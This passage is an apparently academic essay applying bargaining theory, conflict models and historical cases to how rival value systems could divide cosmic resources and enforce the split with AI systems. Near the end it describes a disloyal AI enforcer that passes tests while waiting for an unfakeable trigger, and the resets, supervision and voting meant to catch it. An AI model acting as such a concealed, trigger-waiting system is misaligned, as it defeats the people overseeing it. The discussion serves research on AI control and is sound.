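Suppose A wants a region left wild and B wants it developed, and each one's utility is the fraction of the region used as it wishes. The Nash solution leaves half of the region wild. Then C arrives, who also wants wilderness. If t is the wild fraction, the Nash product is now t × (1 − t) × t, which peaks at t = 2/3. C's arrival therefore raises A's utility from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers B's from 1/2 to 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have kept half of the region wild, because all three then get half of their maximum utility.

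A therefore has a reason to produce allies. With nine supporters of wilderness against B, the Nash solution leaves 90% of the region wild.

This can happen because one decision affects several parties at once. The Nash solution is population monotonic when the parties divide a single good, but Chun and Thomson (1988), in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, found that it may not be with as few as two goods. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, study a resource whose parts differ, such as land, and assume that two pieces together are worth the sum of their separate values. Under that assumption, the Nash solution is population monotonic, and no party prefers another's share to its own.

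Parties lose this protection if they want their territory in one piece, perhaps because a single piece is easier to defend. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) proves that when every share must be a connected piece, no efficient rule that gives each of n parties at least 1/n of the total by its own valuation is population monotonic.

Legislators have faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai write that the allocation of seats in the US House of Representatives produced several paradoxes over two centuries, including one when new states joined, and that Congress changed the rules in response. The current method avoids these paradoxes, but it doesn't guarantee each state a number of seats within one of its exact proportional share.

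### When a party leaves with its share

Parties can also leave, as distant settlers do once cosmic expansion puts them out of contact. A division rule is *consistent* if, after some parties leave with their shares, applying it again to those who remain gives each of them the same share as before.

The Nash solution passes this test. If A, B and C hold 40%, 20% and 40%, and C leaves with its share, A and B have 60% between them. The Nash solution gives A two thirds of that, which is the 40% it already had.

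Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the division between the remaining parties can change when one party leaves with its share. For example, A and C each start with 41%, and B starts with 17%. If C leaves with its 41%, the rule divides the remaining 59% into 36% for A and 22% for B, which gives B an argument for reopening the deal.

Lensberg (1988), in *Stability and the Nash solution*, proved that consistency can replace Nash's original condition about removing options that the parties would not have picked. With the other conditions unchanged, the Nash solution is still the only rule that meets them all. This strengthens the case for it because critics had objected to the replaced condition, as Thomson and Lensberg point out in a 1989 chapter with the same title.

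If A and B are dividing one kind of resource, the Nash solution handles both arrivals and departures well. If they also have to settle shared decisions, such as what happens to the wild region, they may have to choose a rule that handles only one of the two well.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Both properties assume that everybody knows who counts as one party. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out how much the division depends on this. Suppose A, B and C all have linear values and would get nothing without an agreement, so the Nash solution gives each a third. If A and B merge and negotiate as one party, their combined share falls from two thirds to half.

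This is the *joint-bargaining paradox*. The Nash solution gives weight to each party that can refuse to sign, and by merging, A and B have replaced two possible refusals with one. The result is surprising because people usually unite to become stronger. Merging helps A and B only if it improves their fallback. By the earlier formula, the merged party gets two thirds of the resources if it could secure a third without C, while C could secure nothing without it.

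The paradox also works in reverse, so a party can gain by splitting. If A faces only B and divides into two copies that negotiate separately, A's side gets two thirds. With 99 copies, it gets 99%.

Switching to another bargaining rule doesn't help much. If B and 99 copies of A all have linear values and equal fallbacks, every efficient rule that ignores the parties' names gives each of them a hundredth. To prevent this, a rule must take into account where each claimant came from. A weighted Nash solution could divide A's original bargaining weight among its copies, which would leave A's side with half. But a copy that has since developed its own aims could fairly object to being counted as a ninety-ninth of a party.

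### Minds made to order

Raising a human child takes about twenty years, and the child may reject its parents' values. Forethought expects that most of the beings people create after the arrival of artificial general intelligence will be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose the systems' preferences. With enough technology, parents could probably choose the preferences of biological children too. Forethought also imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If resources were divided by headcount, such a regime could use its copies to claim other people's territory.

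A value holder can gain more by designing an ally than by copying itself. Suppose B, whose values are satiable, makes an exact copy of itself. Under the Nash solution, its side's share of the resources rises from 33% to 50%. If B instead builds a mind that shares its aims but has linear values, so that it always wants more, its side gets 60%. Anyone who expects the number of minds to affect the division would therefore build minds with linear values, even if their own are satiable.

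A would respond in kind. Suppose both sides have linear values, each side's share equals its fraction of all the minds, and making each mind takes a thousandth of the total resources. Each side then does best by making about 250 minds, given that the other does the same. Each still gets half the resources but uses half of that to make minds, so together they waste half of the total. Making copying more efficient doesn't reduce the waste. If a mind took only a millionth of the total to make, each side would make 250,000 of them and use just as much.

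The temptation to make copies is strongest for someone with impersonal aims, such as filling the universe with art, because a copy can serve those aims as well as the original. It is weaker for someone who wants resources for personal comfort, because a copy would enjoy its own comfort, not the original's.

### Reopening the split

The most direct way to admit newcomers is to divide everything again. Harless (2017), in *Wary of the worst*, asks how much of its original award a party is guaranteed to keep when others arrive with valid claims. In this model, the resources cannot cover every claim, and nobody receives more than they claim.

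Suppose A and B have agreed to split 100 units, with 60 for A and 40 for B, and C then arrives with a claim to all 100. Three well-known rules for dividing the units give very different results.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards: everyone gets the same amount, up to their claim | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Talmud rule: equal awards until everyone has half their claim, then equal losses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
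| Equal losses: everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount | 27 | 7 | 67 |

If C exaggerated and claimed 200, the first two rules would give the same awards as before, but the equal-losses rule would give C everything.

Harless proves that when m newcomers arrive, no rule can guarantee each original party more than 1/(1 + m) of its award, or guarantee n original parties more than n/(n + m) of their awards on average. This is easiest to see when only one original party has a claim and so receives everything. If m newcomers then arrive with claims equal to that party's, fair treatment leaves it with 1/(1 + m) of the total.

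Among consistent rules that respond smoothly to changes in the stock, only the equal awards rule protects the original group as well as possible when newcomers arrive. The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that gives both the original parties and newcomers the best possible individual guarantee.

These limits apply to rules that depend on the claims but not on the order in which claimants arrived. After 99 arrivals, no such rule can guarantee an original party more than 1% of what it had. Reopening the division benefits unplanned descendants, since they count in full regardless of who made them, but it gives the most to whoever can copy fastest.

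It also helps only those who can make a claim. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and Forethought observes that chickens can't organise or strike, which many groups did when they won better treatment. Designers could also create digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Their servitude might still be wrong, but somebody else would have to make the claim for them.

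### Charging the creator

A second rule keeps the old split and requires whoever creates a new mind to give it resources from their own share. If A makes 99 copies, they share A's half and B loses nothing, so A has no reason to copy itself just to gain resources.

Owners can sometimes manipulate trade to their advantage. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, studies owners who exchange two goods at market prices. In one example, two owners start with 100 units of each good and a third starts with 140 of each. When all three trade, the first two end up with 120 units of the first good and 280 of the second between them. If one of the two stays out of the market, the pair ends up with 157.5 and 285, which is more of both. The pair sell the first good, and withholding part of the supply doubles its price relative to the second. Thomson finds that an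 owner can also gain by lending part of its holdings to an invited guest, who trades and then hands over the resulting goods. Such gains depend on moving the market price, so they should be small where many owners trade.

Deciding how much newcomers get is harder. If every mind makes two successors and leaves each half of what it owns, a member of the tenth generation has about a thousandth of what the founder had. The parties could require creators to give each new mind a minimum endowment. If the minimum were a millionth of all resources, A could create no more than 500,000 minds from its half. But a minimum doesn't help a mind that nobody meant to create, or one whose creator has already spent everything. It also doesn't make the shares fair, because a newcomer's share still depends on the wealth of a creator it did not choose.

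### Keeping a reserve

If the parties promise never to take back an award, they have to reserve some resources for later arrivals. Suppose A and B take 40% each and leave 20% in a reserve. Neither A nor B then falls below 40%, however many newcomers appear.

A reserve will eventually run out if every newcomer gets the same fixed amount. It never runs out if each newcomer gets a tenth of whatever remains, but the first then gets 2% of all resources and the 23rd only about 0.2%. A could also send copies of itself to claim shares. If they took the entire reserve, A's side would hold 60% of all resources, so a reserve limits the gain from copying but doesn't remove it.

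| Entry rule | Copying | Unplanned descendants | Those who had no voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the split | Strongly rewarded | Count in full | Fair to those who can make a claim |
| Creator pays | Little or no reward | Depend on what the creator has left | Unequal from birth |
| Reserve | Rewarded up to the size of the reserve | Covered, but late arrivals get less | Needs a trustee to act for them |

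The last two rules work better together than either does alone. Creators would use their own resources to support the minds they make on purpose, and the reserve would support only minds with no creator able to support them. A's copies would then have no claim on the reserve. Somebody would still have to decide which minds were really unplanned, since A could deliberately create a million allies and call it a mistake. The parties could discourage this by making A return to the reserve whatever it provides to new minds that A's own machines produced. These rules would not be fair in the sense of giving equal shares to everyone who will ever live, but A and B could not do that without knowing how many there will be.

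### When owners change their minds

Even if no new value holders arrive, a split can stop representing the values it was meant to serve. If everyone in A's half comes to share B's values, each region still has its original owner, but the future has become an endpoint in which both halves serve B's values.

Suppose that every century the holders of 1% of A's resources convert to B's values, and nobody converts the other way. A's share falls from half of all resources to 1% in about 39,000 years. If the holders of 0.5% of B's resources also convert to A's values each century, the two values coexist indefinitely, with a third of the resources going to A's and two thirds to B's. Starting from an equal split, A's share comes within a percentage point of a third in about 18,600 years. It would settle at a third even if A had bargained for 90% at the start, so the original bargain doesn't affect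 the long-run split.

Conversion often follows power or pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a religious practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also worries about ideas that usually convert people who merely consider them, and then discourage any further change.

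Moral reflection may instead multiply the number of values. Forethought compares it to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People may agree about morality today only because nobody has reflected for long enough to diverge. Advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods, and people could also change their own minds and bodies. A's half might then serve a thousand different aims, none of which A had when it signed the deal.

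If reflection instead led everyone to the same view, they would agree without anyone having been forced. Forethought thinks such convergence is unlikely. If there is no objective moral truth, people have no reason to settle the details of their values in the same way. Even two people who want to maximise happiness could disagree about what it is, or which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. If there is a moral truth, it may strike most people as so strange that they ignore it. The second argument is weaker, because people might get used to a strange truth over millions of years, especially if they chose to follow whatever they concluded on reflection.

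People may also be able to stop their values from changing. Forethought describes a religious zealot who modifies his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith. Someone could likewise choose to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. If B's followers fixed their values this way and A's did not, B could win converts from A but never lose any, so B's followers would eventually hold everything, even if conversions were rare. A's followers could protect themselves by fixing their values too, but they would lose any chance to correct a moral mistake. Designing the next generation to agree with the present one has the same drawback. Forethought suggests that moral progress, like scientific progress, may depend partly on new people who do not inherit their elders' views.

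A and B could try to prevent drift by assigning each share to a set of values instead of to its owners. Anyone in A's half who converted would lose control of their resources to those who still held A's values. This would formally preserve the mixture, but it would also reward people for pretending to hold A's values. If only 1% of people still held those values and they controlled half of everything, each of them would have 99 times as much as a follower of B. Many of B's followers would therefore claim to have converted, and the parties would need a reliable way to tell what people really valued. Honest followers of A would also have a strong reason to avoid any argument that might change their minds.

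## Keeping an agreement when power shifts

Even if no newcomers arrive and nobody's values change, one party may become strong enough to take more than its agreed share. Within a country, a court can hold the stronger side to a contract. A and B may have no court above them, so each has to consider what the other will want to do once the balance of power has changed.

### The commitment problem

Suppose one unit of resources arrives in every period. If A and B fight, the winner gets everything from then on, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the total to the fighting. At even odds, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a fight, so both prefer an equal split. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, it can expect 0.7 and will no longer settle for half. B can now expect only 0.1, so it would accept any share above that to avoid a fight.

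Because fighting is wasteful, some split is always better for both sides than a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would then ever fight. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which the sides may be unable to reach a bargain they both prefer to war, because one of them would have a reason to break it later.

Suppose both sides know today that A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% next period and stay there. Their discount factor is 0.9. If owning everything forever is worth 1, the present period is worth 0.1 and all later periods together are worth 0.9.

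B can secure 0.4 by fighting now. If it waits, A can push it down to 0.1 of each later period, because B would rather accept that than fight at bad odds. A can offer B the whole of the present period to make up for this, but B would then get only

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

So B fights now, and both sides lose by it. Each gets only 0.4 from the war. If A had given B all of the present period and 35% of each later one, B would have received 0.415 and A 0.585. But A would later have had a reason to break that agreement, because it would have been keeping 65% when it could expect 70% from a fight, and B could see that in advance.

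*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a more generous test of what A can promise. A will be able to secure 0.7 by fighting, so B can believe any promise that leaves A at least that much. A can therefore offer B up to 0.3 of each later period. B's best peaceful outcome is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, still below 0.4.

Write M_A and M_B for what each side can secure by fighting now, and M_A′ for what A can secure next period. In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if

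0.9 × M_A′ − M_A > 1 − (M_A + M_B).

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. Here the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 and the right side is 0.2.

B can reason this way without expecting an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise restraint. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The worry probably made them more willing to risk a war.

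B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain nothing by making new demands, and B would have no reason to fight now. But when the time came, B would prefer a tenth of the resources to a war it would probably lose.

### How fast power can move without a war

A slower shift can end peacefully. Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises by three percentage points a period for ten periods. A can keep B from fighting by giving it 67% of the resources in the first period, lowering that share by three points in each of the next nine periods, and giving it 10% from then on. At every date, continuing the deal is worth exactly as much to B as fighting. A gets 0.6 overall, compared with 0.4 from a war at the start.

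With a discount factor of 0.9, A can compensate B in this way for a rise of up to about 6.7 points a period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 0.6 points, because A can hand over only the present period's resources at once, and a patient party puts little value on a single period. Patience therefore makes a permanent shift in power harder to manage.

Peace does not save the original split, though. The parties avoid a war, but B still ends up with a tenth.

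A may do better by limiting its own growth. Suppose A transfers enough weapons or industry to B to keep A's later chance of winning at 56%. A can then satisfy B with 94% of the present period and 34% of each later one, and A again gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. Fearon compares this with the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The transfer must be irreversible by A.

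The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and claims that the commitment problem significantly raises the risk of a pre-emptive war. A superintelligence could shift power faster than any compensation could match, so a split agreed beforehand would be especially fragile.

### Giving way a little at a time

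The resources that A and B divide may themselves give them power. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it already holds. Suppose A's chance equals its share of the territory, both start with half, and A makes a new demand each period.

With the same costs and discount factor as before, A can take one more percentage point every period without provoking a war. B loses exactly as much by giving up the point as it gains by delaying the cost of fighting for another period. After 40 periods A holds 90%. B's expected payoff from fighting is then zero, so A can take the rest at once, still without a war.

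B can best resist when a small concession would sharply change the odds of winning a war, as when A demands the only mountain pass. B may then fight rather than give it up. Powell shows that if fighting destroys a fixed fraction of everything, the change in the odds must be quite large to make war certain. If fighting destroys a fifth, for example, A's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

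Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

### Wars between equals

A and B can also end up fighting when neither is growing. If whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, each can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, and that smaller ones mainly narrow the range of safe splits. The range is wider when defenders have the advantage. If an attacker wins only 35% of the time, each side can expect 0.25 from attacking, and any split between 25:75 and 75:25 is safe.

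The resources needed to stay armed are a separate problem. Suppose each side must use 0.15 of the total in every period to deter the other. An equal split then leaves each with 0.35, while a war at even odds is worth 0.4 because the winner no longer needs to deter anyone. Powell points out that states may fight for this reason even when the balance of power is steady. Over millions of years, deterrence that uses a small share of resources each year could use up more than one war would.

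A value holder may also be a group with factions. Suppose the faction that runs A takes 80% of A's resources while in office and would get 20% out of office. If peace gives the faction an even chance of staying in office, it can expect half of A's 0.5 share, or 0.25. If victory in a war would keep it in office for good, it can expect 80% of the 0.4 that A expects from war, or 0.32. The faction therefore prefers war, even though war is worse for A as a whole.

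### Agreements that neither side wants to leave

So far, A's rise in power has been permanent. If power moves back and forth instead, the stronger party has a reason to be generous, because it will be weak again one day. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) studies two people with fluctuating incomes who help each other although nobody can force them to.

Suppose a coin toss in each period decides whether A or B controls that period's unit of resources. Each values an amount of resources at the square root of that amount, so each prefers getting half every period to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Whoever has control could keep the whole unit, but the two would then never share again.

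At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the whole unit is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A permanent share of s is worth √s, so a party in control will keep sharing if √s is at least 0.55, or s is at least about 30%. Any fixed split between about 30:70 and 70:30 is therefore self-enforcing.

Suppose they start at 80:20 in A's favour. Nothing changes while A has control. The first time B has control, it would rather leave than go on with 20%, so its share rises to 30%, which is just enough to keep it in the agreement. The split then stays at 70:30 for ever, however the coin lands. Kocherlakota proves that whenever some constant split is self-enforcing, every efficient agreement eventually settles at such a split.

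If the parties are too impatient, no constant split lasts. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best they can do is give 64% to whoever has control and 36% to the other. The shares swing back and forth indefinitely, but both value systems always get some of the resources. Patience helps the agreement when power alternates, whereas it made a permanent shift in power more dangerous.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general rule. The parties keep the ratio of their marginal utilities at its previous-period level, as they would with constant Pareto weights, unless one of them would then prefer to leave. In that case, they change the ratio by the smallest amount that makes that party willing to stay. They don't change it back once the temptation to leave has passed, so a party that gives up resources while it is strong also receives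 more in later periods.

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on data from three Indian villages, where households help each other through gifts and informal loans. It predicted household consumption better than either a model in which everyone shares all risks or one in which past transfers don't matter. It was less accurate about differences between households, because the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted. The villages are good evidence that people can share without formal enforcement, although neighbours could also shame anyone who refused to help.

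The ability to store resources can weaken or strengthen an agreement. A party with large reserves can manage alone more easily, so it has less to lose by leaving. But it can also post some of those reserves as a bond, which it forfeits if it breaks the agreement.

### When the shares return and when they ratchet

The rule of smallest change also applies to A and B when they can fight. Suppose the odds change several times, and each time both sides are surprised and expect the new odds to last. As before, each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

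| A's chance of winning | A's share in splits that both prefer to fighting | A's share under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at the start | 40–60% | 50% |
| 55% | 45–65% | 50% |
| 80% | 70–90% | 70% |
| 65% | 55–75% | 70% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 60% |
| 20% | 10–30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 40% |

The odds are even on three occasions, but A's share differs each time because it depends on which side was strong most recently. Neither side disappears as long as each regains its strength from time to time.

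If A keeps getting stronger, its share can only rise. When A is certain to win a war, the rule gives it 90%, and B keeps 10% because A would lose that much by fighting. If better weapons reduced A's loss to 1%, B would keep 1%. B keeps even this only if A is willing to take no more than the rule allows. If A can make a final demand that B must either accept or fight, B gets nothing.

A ratchet can also arise when only one party is free to leave. Suppose A has bound itself to the coin-toss agreement and B has not. B's share then rises whenever B would otherwise leave, and never falls. It stops rising at 30%, because at that share B would no longer gain by leaving. A one-sided promise therefore leads to an endpoint only if the free party's prospects outside the agreement keep improving.

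### Punishments that the victim would not cancel

In the coin-toss example, A and B keep sharing because a breach would end all sharing. This threat is weak because both would gain by starting to share again after a breach. The permanent breakdown in Marín-Solano's agreeable version of bargaining has the same weakness.

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a test for this. In their weaker sense, an agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never all prefer, even after a breach, to switch to what it prescribes for a different situation.

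Ligon and colleagues explain that, to pass the test, an agreement must punish the offender in a way that benefits the victim. If A keeps a whole unit for itself, it could then receive nothing until it next has control, and 30% from then on. This is as bad for A as the end of all sharing, so it deters A equally well. B gets everything until A next has control and 70% afterwards, the most that any self-enforcing agreement could give it, so B has no reason to let A off. The punishment also wastes no resources.

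The punishment works only because A still prefers 30% to leaving. It would not restrain a party that had become strong enough to take everything permanently.

### Threats to destroy what the other side values

A party can also demand more by threatening to do something its rival hates. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, discusses the *threat point*, an idea from a 1953 paper by Nash. It is the disagreement point when each party chooses what it would do if talks failed to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution based on this point can give a worse outcome than if each party had pursued its own aims.

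Suppose A and B both have linear values and own half of the resources each. They have nothing to trade, so each could keep its half without any deal. B also cares strongly about preventing suffering. For 0.05 units, A could create suffering that B considers as bad as losing 0.4 units. If B believes that A will do this unless they agree on a new split, the disagreement point falls from 0.5 each to 0.45 for A and 0.1 for B. By the earlier formula, A's share becomes

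(1 + 0.45 − 0.1) / 2 = 67.5%.

B loses more than a third of its resources to a threat that A never carries out.

If B could make an equally damaging threat that was just as easy to carry out, the two threats would cancel out and each party would keep half. The danger is greatest for a party whose values give a rival many easy ways to hurt it. A party that only wants more stars is harder to threaten, because a rival has to take or destroy stars to hurt it.

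However, if B refuses to give in, A loses 0.05 by carrying out its threat and gains nothing, unless it wants to frighten someone else. A therefore has to commit in advance to carrying out the threat, and the same AI systems that might enforce a treaty could help it do so. B might respond by committing never to give in. If A learns of this in time, it has no reason to make the threat, but if both have already committed, they get the worst outcome for both.

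Threats of destruction can also protect a weak party, such as the owner of a star system who could destroy its resources before an invader took them. Suppose B can destroy enough during a war to reduce what A can expect from fighting by another 0.2, to 0.5. Then A has no reason to reopen an equal split, even with an 80% chance of winning. The ability to destroy resources can therefore help preserve a mixture or help one side end it.

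### Lebanon's seats in parliament

Lebanon's Christian and Muslim leaders agreed to divide power in 1943, when the country became independent. Under their unwritten National Pact, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians and Muslims would hold seats in parliament in a ratio of 6 to 5, which gave Christians about 55% of the seats. The only official census, in 1932, had put Christians at slightly over half of the population.

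The ratio stayed fixed for 46 years. By the 1970s most observers believed that Muslims were a clear majority, but no government had dared to hold another census. A civil war began in 1975 and killed perhaps 150,000 people. In October 1989, Lebanese deputies meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. They enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 108, which gave Muslims nine more seats and took none from Christians. They also moved much of the president's power to a cabinet divided equally between the two communities.

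The limited-commitment theory fits Lebanon's shares fairly well. They stayed the same while the population changed, then moved by less than five percentage points, and stopped well short of the Muslim share of the population. But in the theory, the parties can make that move peacefully, whereas Lebanon went through 15 years of war.

The commitment problem could explain why, since a president who gave up powers would have had less to bargain with when the next demand came. Disagreement about the ratio can't have been the only obstacle, because a reform plan announced in February 1976 already offered equal numbers of seats, yet the war continued. Uncertainty about who was stronger is not a good explanation either, since fighters usually understand each other's strength after a few years, according to Fearon, whom Powell cites.

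However, population change alone is too slow to meet Powell's condition. Military power shifted faster, because an agreement signed in Cairo in 1969 let Palestinian fighters operate from Lebanon, and many more arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Some accounts therefore treat the war mainly as a result of the Palestinian conflict and of Syrian and Israeli intervention. Others emphasise poverty, especially among Shia Muslims in the south, which a different ratio of seats would not have fixed.

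Outside force also helped the new split survive. Syrian troops stayed in Lebanon until 2005, so the early years of parity do not show that it was self-enforcing. Its survival after they left is better evidence that it was.

### Free and slave states in the US Senate

Each American state has two senators, whatever its population, so the number of free and slave states determined how North and South divided the Senate. This bargain was largely about enslaved people, who numbered nearly four million by 1860 and had no part in making it.

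The free states grew faster than the slave states, and their share of seats in the House of Representatives rose from about 58% in the 1820s to about 62% in the 1850s. The political scientist Barry Weingast argues that having as many slave states as free states protected slavery by giving the slave states a veto in the Senate, and that politicians preserved this balance by admitting states in pairs.

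| Year | Free states | Slave states | Latest admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | Maine and Missouri |
| 1837 | 13 | 13 | Arkansas and Michigan |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 | Florida, Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | California |
| 1859 | 18 | 15 | Minnesota and Oregon |

The veto mattered. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed.

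On this account, the North and South split the Senate evenly for almost 30 years while population shifted against the South. They could not then adjust the split by a small amount, because a section with half the votes can block a law and one with slightly fewer cannot. One new state was therefore like the mountain pass in Powell's model, where a small transfer sharply changes the balance of power.

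The secession of 1860 and 1861 also looks like a commitment problem. Seven slave states seceded between Abraham Lincoln's election and his inauguration. In early 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery in the states, but none of the seven came back. Their leaders had little reason to trust a promise from a free-state majority that was still growing.

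But there are serious objections to giving the Senate balance so much weight. The South lost its equal share of Senate seats in 1850 but did not secede for another decade. With the help of northern Democrats, it won a harsher law on escaped slaves in 1850 and the opening of Kansas and Nebraska to slavery in 1854. The Democratic Party, which needed votes in both North and South, may have protected slavery more than the Senate balance did. If so, the crisis came when the party split in 1860.

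The paired admissions may also have been partly due to the pace of settlement, since migrants were moving west from the North and the South at the same time. Many northerners had come to think slavery was wrong or a danger to free workers, and that change in values would have strained the bargain even if the two sections had grown at the same rate.

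## Enforcement by AI systems and treaties

In Powell's model, B fights today because A cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is strong. B could trust the promise if they built a machine that would carry it out regardless of what A later wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI will make such machines possible. Groups with different values could design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

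"AGI and Lock-In" claims that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and it argues only that the institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. If A and B did build one, that would be a *lock-in*, an event after which the long-run outcome is far less uncertain than before.

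To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an agreement to divide resources between value systems can have only about a one in ten million chance of failing in any given year.

### Storing the agreement and applying it

Storing the agreement is the easiest part of enforcing it. Suppose the agreement and everything needed to interpret it take up 10¹⁵ bits, and each copy of a bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping on any day. A machine compares the copies daily and corrects any bit that differs from the majority. With three copies, about a billion errors would still go uncorrected over a billion years. With five copies, about four would, and with seven, the chance of even one would be about one in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the parties would keep them far apart and replace any that an accident destroyed.

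A perfectly preserved text can still be unclear. Suppose the treaty gives A and B half the stars each, and a thousand years later someone learns to extract energy from black holes. It might be unclear whether a black hole counts as a star under the treaty.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds along with the text of an agreement. The minds could be emulations of the negotiators' brains, or AI systems designed to understand what the negotiators meant. When a dispute arises, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Forethought compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

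The fresh copies may have no answer to recover, because the negotiators never thought about black holes. A's negotiators and B's might also understand the same clause differently, so each party would want its own minds on the panel, and the treaty would need a rule for breaking ties. Expeditions to distant galaxies couldn't wait for a ruling from home, so each could carry the same minds and a procedure for settling differences if expeditions met again.

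### Checking the enforcers against the originals

The systems that do the daily work have to learn, and learning might change what they want. A system that patrols a border for ten thousand years must understand new ships and weapons, and the concepts in its original instructions may shift as it does so. Finnveden and colleagues describe several precautions:

- reset each system often to a state that others have thoroughly tested;
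- let copies that know less about a task supervise the copy that does it, and veto anything dangerous;
- give the same question to many fresh copies, present the evidence in different orders, and take a majority vote;
- examine a system's internal computations for signs that its goals have changed.

If eleven copies of an AI system each have an independent one in ten chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. But if one argument misleads all of them in the same way, voting doesn't help. Giving the copies the arguments in different orders is useful because a verdict that depends on which argument came first is a warning sign.

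A disloyal system might pass every test and wait for a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a very large number. The testers could supervise the system closely whenever something unprecedented appeared. They could also look for disloyal intentions in its computations, if researchers learn to read them well enough.

If a question still caused trouble, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its systems from considering the question again. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and all technological change. This might keep a society stable on Earth for millions of years, but if A and B stopped technological change too early, they would never reach the galaxies they had divided.

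Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "Most important century"*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is a long report of that kind. It treats the arguments about storage and outside threats as solid. It is less confident about alignment (getting AI systems to have the intended goals) and drift, where it finds no convincing objection but cannot rule out every way a system might change. It says that, setting aliens aside, a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years.

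### Why earlier institutions collapsed

The history of states gives little reason to expect an agreement to last a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the causes of much of the past instability.

| Past cause of instability | Example | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | Only if one institution governs everyone |
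| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Largely, since AI systems need not age or die |
| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Yes, once nobody has anything important left to invent |

The effect of the second cause is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the two communist states. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

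For A and B, the first cause is the most serious, because each is a foreign power to the other. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. If B's half of the universe visibly flourished and A's did not, A's followers might lose faith too, even if A's borders were perfectly secure.

Natural disasters should be easier to survive. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because their dust could block sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy instead. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying civilisation this century. At that rate, the chance of destruction over a million years would be about 63%, so machines would have to be much tougher than humans to last that long.

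Rebels would also find it hard to overthrow a dominant institution. AI systems would do all its essential work, so a strike could not stop it, and it could assign a loyal AI system to watch every person. It probably would not need to go that far, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons that could defeat it and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main uncertainty is hacking, because one flaw in a centralised system might affect the whole world at once.

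### A common enforcer or a treaty between powers

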